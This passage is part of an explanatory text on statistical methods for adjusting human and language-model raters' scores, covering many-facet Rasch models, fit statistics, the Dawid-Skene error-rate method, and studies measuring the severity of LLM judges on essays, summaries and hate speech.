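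Thresholds can be the same for all raters or differ between them. A rater who stays near the middle of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, because they give extreme scores only to very good or very bad outputs. Separate thresholds thus adjust for how widely each rater spreads their scores, as dividing by the spread does in z-scores. They can also describe a rater who uses the bottom of the scale freely but avoids the top.

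Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 raters' scores for news summaries by 19 systems. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. The researchers attribute such changes to lenient and harsh raters, but most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so differences in severity should have largely canceled out in the raw averages. They also could not estimate the model for all systems together, so they fitted it to each system separately. Separate fits have separate zero points, as unconnected groups of raters do, which may explain part of the new ranking. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

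### Finding erratic raters

The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Two fit statistics test this assumption by comparing each score a rater gives with the model's expected value and variance for that score.

- Outfit divides each squared difference between the actual and expected score by its variance, then averages the results.
- Infit adds up the squared differences and divides by the sum of the variances.

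Both are close to 1 for a rater who varies as much as the model predicts. A much higher value suggests an erratic rater, and a much lower one suggests an overly predictable rater, such as one who avoids the ends of the scale.

Outfit is more sensitive than infit to a single surprising score. Suppose 99 of a rater's scores vary as predicted, with a variance of 1. The hundredth has a predicted variance of only 0.25, but it differs from the model's prediction by 2 points. Outfit rises to 1.15, but infit rises only to 1.04.

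*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) applied these statistics to ratings of AI answers to veterinary questions. Eighteen veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners scored 4,986 claims from 1 to 5 for how much harm each could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. Three people scored each claim, and their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.46). The paper replaced plain averages with a partial credit model, which is related to the many-facet model and gave each rater a sensitivity to harm and a set of thresholds.

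Apart from one outlier, the raters had similar sensitivities, but their thresholds differed substantially. Subtracting each rater's mean would therefore have missed much of the difference between them. All 18 raters had infit and outfit values between 0.7 and 1.3, which the researchers take as a sign of systematic differences rather than careless scoring. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the estimates was 0.99 for the raters and 0.76 for the claims. The gap is unsurprising, since each rater gave about 830 scores on average and each claim received three. The results show that the raters differed consistently, but not that the adjusted scores are closer to the true potential for harm.

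A severity estimate also averages over changes in a rater's harshness during the work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's severity depend on the previous item and lets the rater's ability to tell good from bad change over time. The dependence on the previous item could capture effects like the lower scores that WMT's raters gave after a damaged translation. But each extra term needs more data, and such a model is much harder to check than a subtracted mean.

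### Language models as raters

Evaluators increasingly use language models as raters, and two studies from August 2026 estimated how severely these models score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and the most severe 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a user could not tell from the correlation how severe a model was.

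On four sets of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. The models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the human raters', so having eleven models and only two humans does not fully explain the models' wider range.

Severity estimates for language models go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Severity can also vary with essay quality, which a single severity value cannot correct. In two of the four English sets, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and hard on strong ones, while in another they did the opposite.

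Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale built from human ratings of hate speech. In the original project, 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human estimates for the comments and questions fixed, then estimated each model's severity from 70 comments that more than 200 people had rated. In this study, a severe rater is slow to see hatefulness. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they saw hatefulness more readily.

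Here too, a single severity score per rater left out a lot. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's severity changed from question to question and found a significant change in 30 of 90 cases. All the models had a low threshold for calling a comment hate speech, but most had a high threshold for saying that it dehumanized people or called for genocide. Four of the nine models also became significantly more severe when the questions came in reverse order.

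The thresholds were also out of order on the most extreme questions, which means that some answers in the middle of the scale were never the most likely choice. The models still agreed well with one another on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters use a scale as its designers intended.

*Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, found that a language model grading school writing was about as severe overall as the human expert.

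Raters can still disagree in other ways even when their severity is estimated correctly. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to 17 language models' ratings. They then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from the predictions. Human experts and the larger language models agreed fairly well about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.09 for how far a summary's ratings differed from the predictions.

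### Estimating how reliable a rater is

The additive model gives careful and careless scores equal weight. MacKay and colleagues extend it by asking assessors how confident they are in each score and weighting the scores accordingly. In the grant competition, a high-confidence score counted three times as much as a medium one and nine times as much as a low one. In the simulations, weighting by confidence reduced the average error by about one more point. Because the weights come from the assessors, an overconfident assessor gains influence, and MacKay and colleagues suggest that evaluators may need to calibrate confidence too.

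Reliability can also come from the ratings themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, but the method works for any choice between categories, such as whether a segment contains a major error:

1. Start with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote.
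2. Estimate from these answers how often each rater gives each kind of wrong answer.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 20 percent of segments contain a major error. A careful rater flags 80 percent of those segments, two careless raters flag 40 percent, and all three wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. If only the careful rater flags a segment, the majority vote says there is no error. With these error rates, the probability of an error is 61 percent:

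0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058 (error)

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036 (no error)

0.058 / (0.058 + 0.036) = 0.61

When the careless raters mark no error, this is only weak evidence that there is none, because they miss most errors. Simple corrections can't make this distinction because they use only each rater's totals or averages. However, the model needs several ratings of the same segments, so it doesn't work for a study with one rating per item. It must also assume that most raters do better than chance, because otherwise swapping "error" and "no error" throughout would explain the ratings equally well.

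Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, object that the model ignores differences between items. Their version adds terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

### When most raters miss the same errors

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but several raters may miss a subtle error for the same reason. Suppose 20 of 100 segments have obvious errors and 20 others have subtle ones. Two hasty raters flag only the segments with obvious errors, and a thorough rater flags all 40.

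| | True precision | True recall | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hasty rater | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Thorough rater | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The estimates come from the solution that best fits the ratings, in which only the 20 obvious errors are real. As a result, the hasty raters look perfect, and half of the thorough rater's marks look false.

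A similar mix of raters could easily occur in practice. If one of the more strictly selected raters in Popov and colleagues' comparison joined a panel of WMT's raters, who marked far fewer errors, a model that estimates reliability from agreement could well treat most of that rater's extra marks as noise. Error-count normalization would give those marks nearly full weight, whether or not they were correct.

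Fit statistics carry the same risk if an organizer uses them to exclude people. A high outfit means that a rater's scores differ from what the other ratings predict, which also happens when an expert is the only rater to recognize a mistranslated legal term. To tell whether the rater is mistaken or right, the organizer has to read some of the disputed segments, preferably with a specialist who doesn't know which rater marked what.

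When raters disagree about values or taste, there may be no single right answer. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a model that sorts raters into groups with similar views and gives each text a separate racism score for each group. In a translation evaluation, such a model could show that one group of raters prefers a literal system and another prefers a fluent one. The organizers would still have to decide which group's preference the published ranking should follow.
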